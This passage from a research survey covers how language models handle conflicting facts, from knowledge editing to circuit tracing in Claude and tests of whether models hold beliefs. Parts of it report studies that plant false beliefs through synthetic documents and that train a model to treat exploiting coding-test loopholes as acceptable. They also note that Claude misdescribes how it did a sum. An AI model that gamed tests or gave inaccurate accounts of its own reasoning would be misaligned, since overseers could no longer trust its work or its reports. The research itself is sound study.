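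Their evidence for that explanation is weak. Without a passage, the models answered only 7–13% of the static and temporal questions correctly, so they often had no accurate memory that could compete with the passage. The researchers also measured how much ten sampled answers differed in meaning, which should reveal competing versions of a fact. In Llama-2, this measure was slightly lower for temporal facts than for static ones, and among temporal facts it had almost no correlation (0.003) with how much the passage influenced the model. The number of edits was the best predictor of that influence, but edits, popularity and the other measures together explained only 14% of the variation.

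Planted facts would allow a better test. Researchers could give the same passage about Niels Cavalli to a conflicted model and its clean copy. If competing versions make a fact harder to update, the passage should change the conflicted model's answers less often than the clean copy's.

### Which version wins

Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, trained Llama-2-7B on two conflicting versions of the lives of 1,000 invented people, each version in a different style. A person might be born in Nanjing in the newspaper-style texts and in Paris in the novel-style ones. The model saw each version equally often. When the researchers compared the probabilities it gave to short statements of the two versions, the newspaper version scored higher 63.9% of the time, where 50% would mean no preference.

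It also preferred newspapers to social media (60.7%) and correct spelling to poor spelling (59.5%), but it had no clear preference between newspapers and scientific reports. It still preferred the newspaper version 64.8% of the time when the test statements sounded like a novel, so it wasn't just matching styles. The effect depended heavily on the kind of fact. The model preferred newspapers to novels for 80% of birth dates but only 55% of employers. Larger Pythia models more strongly preferred newspapers to social media.

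Li and colleagues propose that a model learns which kinds of text tend to agree with the rest of its training data, and gives those more weight. To test this, they attributed conflicting biographies of the same people to two groups of invented newspapers. For some people, neutral biographies supported one group's version nine times as often as the other's. The model came to prefer that group's version even for people who had no neutral biographies. The effect appeared even when the only clue to a text's group was whether its volume number was above or below 1,000.

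With the same procedure, the preference for newspapers disappeared when as many neutral texts agreed with the novels as with the newspapers, and it reversed when nine in ten agreed with the novels. Formal language alone therefore doesn't cause the preference. The preference probably arises because formal texts agreed with other texts more often in the original training, although these experiments changed models only after that training.

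A true version might also have an advantage because errors vary while the truth stays the same. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested this by training small models from scratch on mathematics problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. The usual comparison, between the probabilities of the correct solution and a single wrong one, is misleading here. Suppose a model has learned only that half of all solutions are wrong and that errors take twelve equally likely forms. It gives the correct solution a probability of 50% and each wrong one about 4%, so the correct solution scores higher in every comparison even though the model gives wrong solutions the same total probability.

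Krestnikov instead compares the correct solution with all the possible wrong ones together:

$$\text{share} = \frac{c}{c + w_1 + w_2 + \dots + w_n}$$

Here $c$ is the probability of the correct solution, and $w_1$ to $w_n$ are the probabilities of the $n$ possible wrong ones. A model that reproduces the frequencies in its training text scores 50%. When the errors were random, the model with 86 million parameters scored 59.0%, although it had preferred the correct solution in 87.4% of the usual comparisons. Smaller models showed no preference for correct solutions. When the wrong solutions followed one consistent false rule, the share stayed between 43.5% and 48.8% at every size up to 86 million parameters. It fell slightly short of 50% mainly because the false solutions were shorter. Correct solutions did have a slight advantage over a different false rule, which corrupted only the first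 multiplication, so consistency isn't the only factor.

Li and colleagues' comparison doesn't have this flaw, because each style contained only one version of each fact. Together, the two studies suggest that a false version can compete well if it is consistent and appears in texts that otherwise agree with the rest of the data. Models show a similar preference when the conflicting text is in the prompt. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) finds that the apparent source affects which of two conflicting documents a model follows, and that the preferences models state when asked differ significantly from their behavior.

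### Whether the old fact survives

The models described so far learned both versions of a fact together. Developers more often want to change a fact that a model already has, for example by editing a few weights. *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing* (Xie, Cao and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of changing the US president from Joe Biden to Donald Trump. The edited model completed "The President of the United States is" with Trump's name, but went back to Biden's when the question "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?" came first.

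AlphaEdit, a recent editing method, succeeded on every fact in the main test when the prompt had no added context. When the prompt began with a Wikipedia summary of the old answer, the model gave the old answer 72.5% of the time. The researchers kept only prompts that had brought back the old answer after an edit by at least one of three other methods, so this figure is not the failure rate for edits in general.

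Xie and colleagues traced the reversals to attention heads in late layers whose output decodes to the old answer. In a Llama model edited with another method, ablating these heads lowered the old answer's average probability from 57% to 36% and raised the new one's from 16% to 21%. They conclude that the heads still contain the old fact. But the added text names the old answer, so the heads may be copying it from the prompt. If a prefix about another politician made the model give that politician's name just as often, copying would be the better explanation.

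A slower method trains the model on documents that take a false claim for granted. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) had a language model write 40,000 news articles, textbook pages and similar texts for each false fact. They mixed these with an equal number of ordinary web pages and trained Llama 3.3 70B on the result. The 24 false facts ranged from plausible news to the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. For comparison, they also inserted the facts with AlphaEdit and, separately, stated them in a persuasive prompt.

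The tests checked whether a model applied a false claim across different tasks and whether it held to the claim when challenged. To see whether a model believed that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, the researchers asked it to write software for a smart oven or estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. To challenge the belief, they told the model that it had just been trained on something false, and had a second model argue against the claim over four turns.

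The edited models rarely used the new fact in related tasks. The prompted models used it but often abandoned it when challenged. The models trained on documents were good at both using the fact and sticking to it when challenged, except when it contradicted basic knowledge. Encouraging a trained model to reason for longer, up to about 1,200 tokens, made little difference. The comparison was somewhat unfair to AlphaEdit, which is designed for single statements, so the researchers had to split each detailed story into separate edits.

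Even successful training can leave the old fact in place. The model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when the researchers asked it to find errors in a text that stated it. A model trained on the cake claim sometimes wrote that 350°F was the usual advice, then settled on 450°F. Both models evidently had access to both versions, and the task determined which one the gravity model used.

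For more plausible facts, Slocum and colleagues looked for signs of the old version inside the model. A probe trained on ordinary true and false statements usually classified the planted claim as true and the original as false. But it gave similar results when the claim appeared only in the prompt and the weights had not changed, so this result can't establish that the old fact is gone. Stricter probes, trained on a smaller model to separate planted falsehoods from true statements, identified all but some of the most plausible falsehoods. The researchers caution that these probes may have detected the documents' unusual style instead of disbelief.

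A model can also act on a false fact without losing the true one. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, trained Qwen3-8B on documents about thousands of false facts, with each document preceded by a label stating the fact. They also trained it to answer as before when the label was missing or empty. When given a label stating a false fact it had never seen, the model acted on the fact without citing the prompt in 86% of simple questions, compared with 9% for the original model. It also used such facts in estimates and causal reasoning, in many cases nearly as often as models trained on documents about that one fact. A model's use of a new fact across many kinds of questions is therefore poor evidence that the new fact has replaced the old one. The two methods differed more when the models were challenged, as those trained on a single fact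 held to it for longer.

However, training on a single fact reduced the model's ability to tell real people and places from invented ones, which the labelled training mostly preserved. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that *narrow finetuning* also biases the model's internal states towards the planted subject. It finds that mixing unrelated text into the documents reduces this bias but also affects how far the model accepts the claim. Facts planted this way may therefore be poor stand-ins for facts learned in ordinary training. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) adds that the model may be playing a role, or may accept the claim only in some contexts.

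Later training can reveal an old association that these tests miss. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents that present exploiting loopholes in coding tests as acceptable. The model's output then reflected this view in answers to direct questions, related tasks and debates. But after further training to exploit such loopholes, it behaved worse in other situations than models that had not been trained on the documents. The old association between cheating and misconduct had apparently survived, and the documents may have strengthened it. In a separate experiment, documents linked loopholes to particular ethical views that the model had not already associated with them. These documents did shape later training as intended.

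## Tracing circuits in a production model

Slocum and colleagues trained a model on a false law of gravity. It used the law to solve problems, but marked it as false when checking a text for errors. Using a fact and judging it may therefore involve different pathways, as the behavioural gap between producing and judging answers also suggests. To test this, researchers have to trace a particular answer back through the model to the words that led to it. Anthropic did this in 2025 with Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model it had released in October 2024.

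### Features, edges and attention

Single neurons are hard to interpret because most respond to many unrelated things. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues therefore trained a second network to reproduce the output of a model's MLPs with units called features, only a few of which are active at once. Many features respond to one recognisable concept, such as Texas. The network for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features.

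An attribution graph shows which features influenced which others on a single prompt. Each active feature is a node, and the edge from an earlier feature $s$ to a later feature $t$ has the weight

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is how active $s$ is and $w_{s \to t}$ is the strength of the connection. The total input to $t$ is the sum of the edges that lead to it. A graph can have millions of edges even for a short prompt, so a program removes the least influential ones, and the researchers then group similar features by hand.

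Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used these graphs to study how Claude completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". They found two pathways within the weights that support the same answer. In one, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to promote "Austin". The other leads straight from Dallas to "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated features for California instead, Claude answered "Sacramento", so the longer pathway does affect the answer.

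The sums in these graphs work only because the researchers fix every attention weight at the value it had on that prompt. A graph therefore shows what information a head moved but not why the head attended where it did. For example, when Claude had to choose the year the Second World War ended, the graph contained an edge from option "B" to the answer "B" but did not show why Claude picked B over A.

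Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, filled this gap. Before the softmax, a head's attention score for two positions is a product of their residual streams, so it can be split into contributions from pairs of features:

$$\text{score} = x_q^{\top} W x_k = \sum_{i}\sum_{j} a_i\, b_j \left(f_i^{\top} W g_j\right) + \text{remainder}$$

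Here $x_q$ is the stream at the position the head attends from, $x_k$ is the stream at the position it attends to, and $W$ is a matrix that belongs to the head. The features $f_i$ are active at the first position with strengths $a_i$, and $g_j$ are active at the second with strengths $b_j$. Kamath and colleagues also recorded how much each head contributed to each edge. In the question about the war, the important heads attended to the correct option because a "correct answer" feature was active at "1945".

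### Is a banana yellow?

Kamath and colleagues asked Claude whether the colour of a banana is yellow, and it answered "Yes". When they replaced "yellow" with "red", it answered "No". They expected Claude to recall the colour of bananas and then compare it with the colour in the question, but they found no clear evidence of this.

They traced each answer backwards. "Yes" came from features for correct answers, which received input from a feature for plausible properties of things. "No" came from features for false statements about equalities, which received input from a feature for discordant statements. Each of these features was active on only one of the two prompts.

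Further back, the two graphs looked much the same. In both, the strongest inputs came from the word "banana", where some features represented bananas and others represented nouns in general. The slight differences between the inputs didn't explain why they led to "plausible" in one case and "discordant" in the other.

Different attention heads carried the information depending on the colour in the question. Kamath and colleagues call the heads that carried it when the question contained "yellow" concordance heads, and those that carried it when the question contained "red" discordance heads. Pairing yellow with banana raised the concordance heads' attention to "banana" and lowered that of the discordance heads, while pairing red with banana did the reverse. A head can therefore detect that a colour fits a fruit without any part of the model having to identify the fruit's colour first.

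To test this, the researchers kept the question about yellow but changed what the two sets of heads received from the colour's position, weakening a "yellow" feature and strengthening a "red" one. With only moderate steering, the concordance heads attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended more, and Claude's answer changed from "Yes" to "No". The rest of the model still received "yellow", so any separate mechanism that recalled the banana's colour and compared it with the one in the question should have kept favouring "Yes", and these heads would have had to outweigh it.

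Scaling the output of one concordance or discordance head could also change the answer, and scaling several together had a stronger effect. Changing "No" to "Yes" through the concordance heads took more steering than changing "Yes" to "No" through the discordance heads. Kamath and colleagues suggest that several concordance heads may each check a different aspect of a claim, so all have to agree, whereas one clear mismatch is enough to reject it. A person can likewise reject 24 × 4 = 1,023,331 at a glance because the number is far too large.

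The same heads appear to check sums. Claude answered "Yes" when asked whether 18 + 5 = 23 and "No" when asked whether 18 + 6 = 23. Features for numbers five apart were active at "23". Paired with "5", these features raised the concordance heads' attention and lowered the discordance heads'. Paired with "6", they did the opposite. Again, there was no clear sign that Claude first worked out the sum. The evidence is weaker than for the banana example because Kamath and colleagues report only attention patterns and feature pairs for the sums, not steering experiments.

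Whether Claude judges the colour of a banana without recalling it depends on what counts as recall. Kamath and colleagues found that the concordance heads' matrices tend to give high scores to pairs of similar features. A head that matches similar features could connect "yellow" to "banana" only if something resembling yellow were already present at "banana". Earlier layers may well have added it there, as they do with facts about countries. Recall and judgement would then share their first steps, even though the judgement never produces the word "yellow" as an intermediate result.

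### The experiment in the press

MIT Technology Review described the experiment in a January 2026 article, which quotes the Anthropic researcher Josh Batson comparing a model to a book whose pages disagree. The news site The Decoder summarised that article in *AI models don't have a unified "self"*, which says that Claude uses different mechanisms to know that bananas are yellow and to confirm that the statement is true. It adds, "These mechanisms aren't connected to each other", and says that models contradict themselves because their answers come from different parts with no central authority to coordinate them.

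This goes well beyond the experiment. Claude was right about both colours, so its answers did not contradict each other. Both questions asked for a yes or no, so the experiment traced two outcomes of judging a statement, not how Claude names a banana's colour. Kamath and colleagues conclude that models have distinct mechanisms for computing an answer and for validating one, but distinct mechanisms can still be connected. The concordance and discordance heads receive the same banana and colour features, and both feed into the choice between "Yes" and "No".

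To test the stronger claim, researchers could switch off the concordance heads and then ask Claude what colour a banana is. The two abilities would be separable if Claude still answered "yellow" but could no longer judge the statement, and if some other change left it able to judge the statement but not to name the colour. Even then, the pathways might agree about every fruit. To show a contradiction, researchers would need a case in which Claude names one colour but accepts a statement that gives another.

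### Computing a sum and checking it

In *The Validation Gap*, Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) found something closer to a contradiction in four open models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters. They gave the models solved word problems ending in lines such as "5 + 8 = 13. Thus, Jane has 13 apples" and had them label each solution valid or invalid. When a solution had a wrong number in place of one of the two 13s, accuracy ranged from about 60% in Qwen2.5-1.5B to 99% in a version of that model trained for mathematics.

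The models did much worse when the equation and the sentence after it gave the same wrong answer, as in "5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 16 apples". Qwen2.5-1.5B was right in only 12% of these cases. But all four models gave the correct sum every time when they had to complete the equation themselves.

Bertolazzi and colleagues traced the failure to attention heads in the lower and middle layers, which they call consistency heads. These heads attend strongly from one number to the other when their digits match, so they compare the two numbers in the text with each other, not with the true sum. The researchers then ran Qwen2.5-1.5B on problems in which the same error appeared twice, replacing the output of six consistency heads with their output from a problem in which only the equation was wrong. This made the model much better at detecting the error.

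The true sum becomes available too late for this check. A probe could read it from the residual stream only in layers above the consistency heads. The researchers therefore took the state at layer 22, at the first digit of the "16" in the equation, and added it to layer 1 at the second digit. The late layers at the first digit are predicting what follows "5 + 8 = 1", so this state presumably contains the correct "3". Adding it early lets the middle layers compare it with the "6". Accuracy on the repeated errors rose by about 81 percentage points, and accuracy on single errors did not fall much. Rejecting every solution would not have produced this gain, because the researchers counted an answer as right only if the model also accepted the matching error-free solution.

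In these models, two pathways disagree about the same sum. One can compute 13 while the other does not reject 16. The cause seems to be the order of the layers, since information in layer 22 cannot reach a middle layer within the same pass. A model that writes out its working could avoid the problem, because any number it writes enters again at the first layer. The intervention has a similar effect without the model writing anything.

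Kamath and colleagues cite work by Bertolazzi and colleagues to support their own conclusion, but the heads in the two studies do different things. Claude's heads detected the error in 18 + 6 = 23, which requires some knowledge of numbers, whereas the small models' heads mainly compared digits in the text. Bertolazzi and colleagues tested only small models, and only on sums of two single-digit numbers, so their result may not apply to larger models or harder problems.

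### Adding 36 and 59

Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude adds two numbers when it has to answer immediately. For 36 + 59, one pathway estimates the size of the sum. Features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 activate a feature for sums near 92. Another pathway uses only the last digits. Its feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9 activates a feature for sums that end in 5. Only 95 is both near 92 and ends in 5.

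The two pathways don't disagree, and neither could give the answer alone. Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, call them complementary pathways within one computation. They warn that a crude step doesn't prove that a model fails to understand the task, since a method that is exact overall can include a crude estimate.

When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude how it had got 95, it wrote that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and added the tens. Schools teach this method, but the graph shows a different one. The researchers also traced the answer "95" in this conversation and found the same features as before, so Claude had not switched to the school method. They attribute the mismatch to Claude having learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, none of which described the method that training had produced inside the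 model.

So the pathway that produces the explanation seems to get little or no information about how Claude did the sum. This differs from a clash between two stored facts, because the sum and the explanation both lead to 95. But Claude can still misdescribe its own reasoning when its answer is correct.

The features for adding last digits also work outside arithmetic problems. In a list of references, Claude had to predict the year in which volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* appeared. The answer is 1995, and the feature for adding 6 and 9 was active because the volume number ends in 6 and the year before the journal's founding ends in 9. When the researchers replaced this feature with one for adding 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998.

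A feature can directly promote a wrong answer while also helping to compute the right one. Given (4 + 5) × 3, Claude correctly answered 27. The features for 4 + 5 directly promoted the wrong answer, "9". But together with features for the type of expression, they also activated later features that used 9 as an intermediate step. Anyone who measured only the direct effect of the 4 + 5 features on the output would have concluded that they worked against the right answer.

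### Recognising a name

Lindsey and colleagues found competing routes when they asked Claude which sport is played by Michael Batkin, a name it did not recognise. Features related to sport promoted the names of sports, while a group of "can't answer" features promoted an apology, and Claude apologised. The "can't answer" features are active by default whenever a user asks Claude something, and features for unfamiliar names strengthen them.

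When the question was about the basketball player Michael Jordan, features for known people and known answers suppressed the "can't answer" features, and Claude answered "Basketball". Recognising the name weakens the pathway that leads to an apology, whereas in the invented example about Warsaw and London, each pathway adds its points regardless of what the other does.

Steering the features supported this account. When the researchers activated the "known answer" features in the question about Batkin, Claude named an apparently random sport, such as chess. When they suppressed those features in the question about Jordan, Claude sometimes gave uncertain answers such as "Hypothetical". But activating the features for unfamiliar names did not make Claude decline to answer about Jordan, and the interventions generally had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity. Lindsey and colleagues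 take this as a sign that they had found only part of the mechanism.

Claude can also answer confidently because it recognises a name, without having retrieved the fact. Asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude named a famous paper on image recognition that Karpathy did not write. Some of the features for known people and known answers were active, though more weakly than for Jordan, and suppressing them enough made Claude decline to answer. Claude's familiarity with Karpathy's name therefore seems to have kept it from declining, even though it could not recall a paper.

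### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They published successful cases from which they had learned something, so these cases show that a mechanism exists but not how common it is. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, adds that understanding the circuits took a few hours of work even for prompts of tens of words. Claude 3.5 Haiku was a lightweight model when it came out and is old by the standards of late 2026.

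The graphs describe an imperfect substitute for the model. When Ameisen and colleagues replaced all the MLPs in a smaller, 18-layer test model with features, the substitute and the original agreed on the most likely next word for 50% of a set of prompts that excluded the easiest ones. To study a particular prompt, the researchers correct the substitute by adding the difference between it and the original at each step. This correction guarantees that the two give the same output, but the substitute might still reach that output in a different way.

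These corrections appear in the graph as error nodes, which nobody can interpret. When Kamath and colleagues studied the question about the war, error nodes hid part of how Claude had identified "1945" as correct. Their method also doesn't find important inhibitory effects automatically, so researchers have to search for them by hand.

These gaps matter most for the claim that Claude did not recall the banana's colour before judging it. If the recall had happened in an error node, the graph would look the same as if it had never happened. The evidence that the concordance and discordance heads affect the answer is much stronger, because the researchers tested this by steering Claude itself.

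Compensation can complicate steering too. In another example, Kamath and colleagues had to change 3–10% of Claude's attention heads to stop it from copying a name from earlier in the text. When they kept the attention patterns of all the other heads fixed, they needed to change fewer than half as many, so the other heads had probably been compensating.

### How many circuits does a task have?

Even a perfect graph might show only one of several circuits that can do the same job. Chen, Jin and colleagues tested this, mainly on GPT-2, in *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (ICML 2026). They used the sentences about John and Mary, in which GPT-2 has to name the person who receives something. A program searched for a small set of connections between components that could do the task with every other connection set to zero. It then searched again, with a penalty for reusing connections found in the first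 search.

This gave two circuits, A with 1,158 connections and B with 1,289, out of roughly 32,500 in the model. Each favoured the right name every time. The circuits shared 96 connections, or 4.1% of those in either circuit. Chen and colleagues call this close to chance, although two random sets of these sizes would share only about 46. The researchers also found similar pairs for eight other tests, mostly of grammar, with overlaps between 5% and 11%. Across 20 searches on the sentences about John and Mary, only 11 connections appeared in every circuit.

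Chen and colleagues argue that all these circuits, unlike backup heads, are active in normal operation. If A and B were independent, the model should still work without one of them. But when the researchers removed only A, accuracy fell to 46%, about chance, even though more than 90% of B remained. Either the few connections that A and B share are essential, or other parts of the model interfere with B. The search also favoured circuits whose removal does damage over circuits the model could do without.

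A circuit that works alone may not work the same way inside the model. Chen and colleagues narrowed the 11 shared connections down to a circuit of three that gave the right name 86.7% of the time. It runs from the text through the first MLP and the head L10H7 to the output. L10H7 is the head that suppresses copying, and in the complete model it lowers the score of the right name. In the small circuit, nothing directs its attention, so it presumably attends to all the words equally and suppresses each name every time it occurs. If Mary is giving something to John, "Mary" occurs twice and "John" once, so "John" ends up with the higher score.

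None of the three connections is indispensable on its own, but when the researchers removed all three from the circuits they had already found, average accuracy fell to 52.3%. When they banned all three from a new search, they found no circuit with an accuracy above 80%. They found accurate circuits without the three connections only when they treated the two possible orders of the names as separate tasks. The number of circuits therefore depends on how one defines the task.

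How much the circuits overlap also depends on how closely they have to match the model. With another search method, the overlap was as low as 6.4% when circuits only had to favour the right name, and as low as 34% when they had to reproduce the model's probabilities for every possible next word. Many different sets of components can put "John" ahead of "Mary", but fewer can also match the rest of the model's predictions.

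Simple addition can produce many circuits. Suppose ten heads each add 1 point to John's lead, and a circuit passes the test if its heads add at least 3 points. Any three heads will pass, so there are 120 passing circuits of three heads. It would be odd to say that the model has 120 mechanisms for finding the name. Chen and colleagues similarly explain their finding by saying that a model has so many possible sets of connections that very different sets add up to nearly the same result.

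Researchers disagree about whether the differences between such circuits matter. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* finds that circuits made of different parts can carry out the same computation. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), which examines how conclusions about circuits change with reasonable choices of method, treats this as the strongest objection to its approach, because if the circuits all do the same thing, it hardly matters which one a search returns. But the paper reports that its own circuits were not functionally interchangeable.

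Different tasks can share a circuit, so counting tasks doesn't reveal how many circuits a model has. Queloz and Beckmann describe an experiment on Llama-3.1-8B in which the same 28 neurons did the main calculation for ordinary sums and for questions about months, weekdays and hours. To find the month eight months after June, the model added 8 and 6 and later converted 14 into February.

We can't tell how many stores of knowledge a model has, let alone how many beliefs, by counting its circuits. The two pathways for 36 + 59 are parts of one calculation, and many of the circuits that Chen and colleagues found may be different samples of the same circuit. Pathways disagree only if they favour incompatible answers, as in the small models that compute 13 but accept 16. A well-tested circuit may also be only one of several that can do the same job. Queloz and Beckmann use the term "localisation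 fallacy" for concluding that a model lacks a sound method because a known circuit is inactive. If Claude's concordance heads were inactive on a new question, Claude might still be checking the statement with other heads.

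## Checking inner states against standards for belief

To count a model's beliefs, we first need to know what would make something inside it a belief. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, by the philosophers Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), proposes four conditions. These are meant to identify a state that marks a sentence as true or false, or as more or less likely, and that the model uses when it works out what to write. Economists can infer a person's beliefs from the bets the person accepts, but this doesn't work for a model, which can't collect winnings. Herrmann and Levinstein look inside the model instead, because researchers can read and change every number there.

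### Four conditions

Accuracy requires the state to be right about subjects on which the model ought to have true beliefs, such as capital cities, but not about disputed questions, such as whether humans have free will. Coherence requires a sentence and its negation to get opposite verdicts, and two wordings of one claim to get the same verdict. The state should also cover combined claims, such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author". Uniformity requires one way of reading the state to work for every subject, so that a method developed on cities also works on numbers. Use requires the model to rely on the state when it produces its output, as a person relies on a belief.

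Each condition is a matter of degree. Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether a belief must also be stable over time. There is a separate dispute over whether norms of coherence apply to models at all.

A state can meet one condition for belief and fail another. For example, suppose a prompt says that the capital of Poland is London, and two signals inside the model score sentences from 0 (false) to 1 (true). One signal responds to how strongly a city is associated with Poland, and the other follows the prompt.

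| Sentence | Correct verdict | Association signal | Prompt signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warsaw is the capital of Poland | true | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| London is the capital of Poland | false | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Warsaw is not the capital of Poland | false | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| London is not the capital of Poland | true | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The association signal is perfectly accurate on the first two sentences. But it ignores the word "not", so it is wrong about the other two, and its scores for the first sentence and that sentence's negation add up to 1.8 instead of 1. The prompt signal is perfectly coherent but wrong about every sentence. The table doesn't show whether the model uses either signal.

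Something like the association signal has misled researchers before. In 2023 Azaria and Mitchell trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal states, to tell true sentences from false ones. Their test sentences contained no negations. When Herrmann and Levinstein added some, accuracy on common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even when they trained the probes on other negated sentences. Searching for a coherent signal instead doesn't solve the problem, because "most Westerners believe this" is also a roughly coherent property of sentences.

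Competing pathways threaten coherence most directly. Rewording a question can switch a model from the context answer to the memory answer, as it did in Qwen3-14B, so a state that simply tracked the printed answer would represent the same claim as true under one wording and false under another. Uniformity is at risk if a model judges claims about capitals by recalling the capitals but judges sums by whether the digits look plausible. Use is at risk if the state behind a model's yes-or-no judgements has no effect when the model has to produce the answer itself. Accuracy is the least threatened of the four standards, since each pathway can be right about most ordinary questions.

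A model that gives inconsistent answers could still have a belief-like state, because later copying could override a coherent state in earlier layers. Herrmann and Levinstein also consider a model that tracks the truth piecemeal. They say it would have beliefs in some sense, but no single internal representation of them.

### How far models meet the conditions

Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, tested all four conditions with linear probes on the residual stream and on single attention heads. Large models did well on accuracy. Steering along the probes' directions reliably changed the models' behaviour, which is evidence of use. Probes trained on diverse data found truth directions that were consistent across subjects, as uniformity requires. Coherence was only moderate. Single heads gave the most encouraging results. Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that models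 can have beliefs on accounts such as minimal functionalism, under which, roughly, a state only has to play a belief's role to count as one.

Moderate coherence would be expected if pathways compete, but it has other possible causes. Herrmann and Levinstein cite work by Marks and Tegmark in which the direction for truth differed between positive and negative statements about cities. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, found that a probe's output for a sentence can depend on related sentences that come before it. Some of this dependence is reasonable, since a believer should respond to evidence, but it makes a belief harder to measure. An imprecise probe would also produce a moderate score, even for a perfectly coherent state.

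The result for uniformity conflicts with older findings. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024), by Orgad and colleagues, reports that probes trained to detect a model's errors on one dataset failed on others, and concludes that models encode truthfulness in several ways. *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (2026) describes two of them. The truthfulness signal mostly depends on information that flows from the question to the answer when the model has learned the relevant fact, and otherwise comes from patterns within the answer itself. The first pathway is more common for well-known people and places.

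The two sets of findings may be compatible. A probe trained on many subjects could learn a direction that picks up both signals, and that direction would look uniform even though two mechanisms produce the signals. A stricter test would be to train the probe only on questions whose answers the model knows, then apply it to questions whose answers the model doesn't know.

Even a highly accurate detector may be tracking something other than truth. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) argues that internal signals mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something about the subject. Some errors also come from recall, because the model has learned a strong but misleading association, as it would have if it named Sydney as the capital of Australia. Detectors for Llama models scored between 0.48 and 0.69 on such errors, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They did better on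 errors without such a link to the subject.

Herrmann and Levinstein doubt that researchers can find stable beliefs from behaviour alone, but Smolin and Wilder (2026) had some success in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. They gave models 500 cases in each of three areas: patients who might have kidney disease, players who might be the werewolf in a party game, and survey experiments with unknown results. For each case they asked 16 questions whose answers all depended on the same uncertain fact. They inferred one number between 0 and 1 from some of them, treated it as the model's degree of belief, and used it to predict the rest of the answers.

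For the most capable models, these predictions ranked the answers correctly about 80–95% of the time. Weaker models were less predictable. Smolin and Wilder also tried giving each case two hidden numbers, which should have improved the predictions if different answers came from rival beliefs, but they found no detectable improvement. This is good evidence of coherence in these tasks. However, the test provides little evidence about context-memory conflict, because most of the information about each case was in the prompt and the questions didn't put that information in conflict with anything the model had memorised.

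### Which answer dominates while a model reasons

In *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) measured two competing answers while a model wrote out its reasoning. They were testing a proposed indicator of consciousness, but their measure can be applied to any two rival answers. In one example, the prompt states that George Auriol worked in London and then asks where he worked, while the answer from the model's memory is Paris. The researchers used Llama-3.3-70B and Gemma-3-27B, and kept only questions that the model answered correctly when the prompt didn't include the false claim.

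The measure starts with the residual stream at one layer and one position in the reasoning. The researchers take this vector and insert it into a separate run of the model, in place of "x" in the sentence "Sure, I'll tell you about x". If the model goes on to mention Paris, they count the vector as containing "Paris". Like the logit lens, this decodes an intermediate state, but the model does the decoding by writing text. Because one attempt may fail, they insert each vector at several layers and count a single mention as enough. For a vector $h$ and an answer $b$, the score is

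$$\psi(h, b) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } b \text{ appears in any of the resulting texts} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The dominance of an answer is its average score over all $N$ positions and $L$ layers:

$$D(b) = \frac{1}{N L} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \sum_{l=1}^{L} \psi(h_i^{l}, b)$$

Suppose the researchers test ten vectors and find "Paris" in six and "London" in three. The dominance scores are 0.6 and 0.3, so "Paris", the answer from memory, leads by 0.3. A vector can count towards both answers. In the main analysis, Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues used a band of middle and upper layers where the signal was clearest, and excluded positions where neither answer appeared.

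The table gives the median lead of the memory answer on factual questions. A negative number means that the context answer was ahead.

| What the prompt added to the question | Gemma | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| A neutral mention of the false answer | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| The false claim, and an instruction to trust its own knowledge | −0.01 | 0.26 |
| The false claim, from an anonymous Reddit post | −0.22 | 0.27 |
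| The false claim alone | −0.35 | 0.21 |
| The false claim, from an encyclopaedia | −0.40 | 0.20 |
| The false claim, and an instruction to trust the user | −0.49 | 0.12 |

A neutral mention, such as "Ankara is a city" before a question about the capital of Afghanistan, had little effect compared with an assertion, so the measure responds to more than the presence of a word in the prompt. Both models also moved further towards the claim when the prompt attributed it to a better source.

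Dominance was related to the final answer. The memory answer had usually been ahead during the reasoning when the models gave it, and behind when they gave the context answer. Its lead correlated with its logit just before the final answer at 0.73 in Llama but only 0.44 in Gemma.

To test whether dominance has a causal effect, the researchers added a vector containing the losing answer to the residual stream at every tenth token of the reasoning, stopping before the final answer. On factual questions, this moved the difference between the two answers' logits in the intended direction 67–85% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Shifts too small to change the answer also counted as successes, so the result shows that dominance has some influence, but not how often it decides the outcome.

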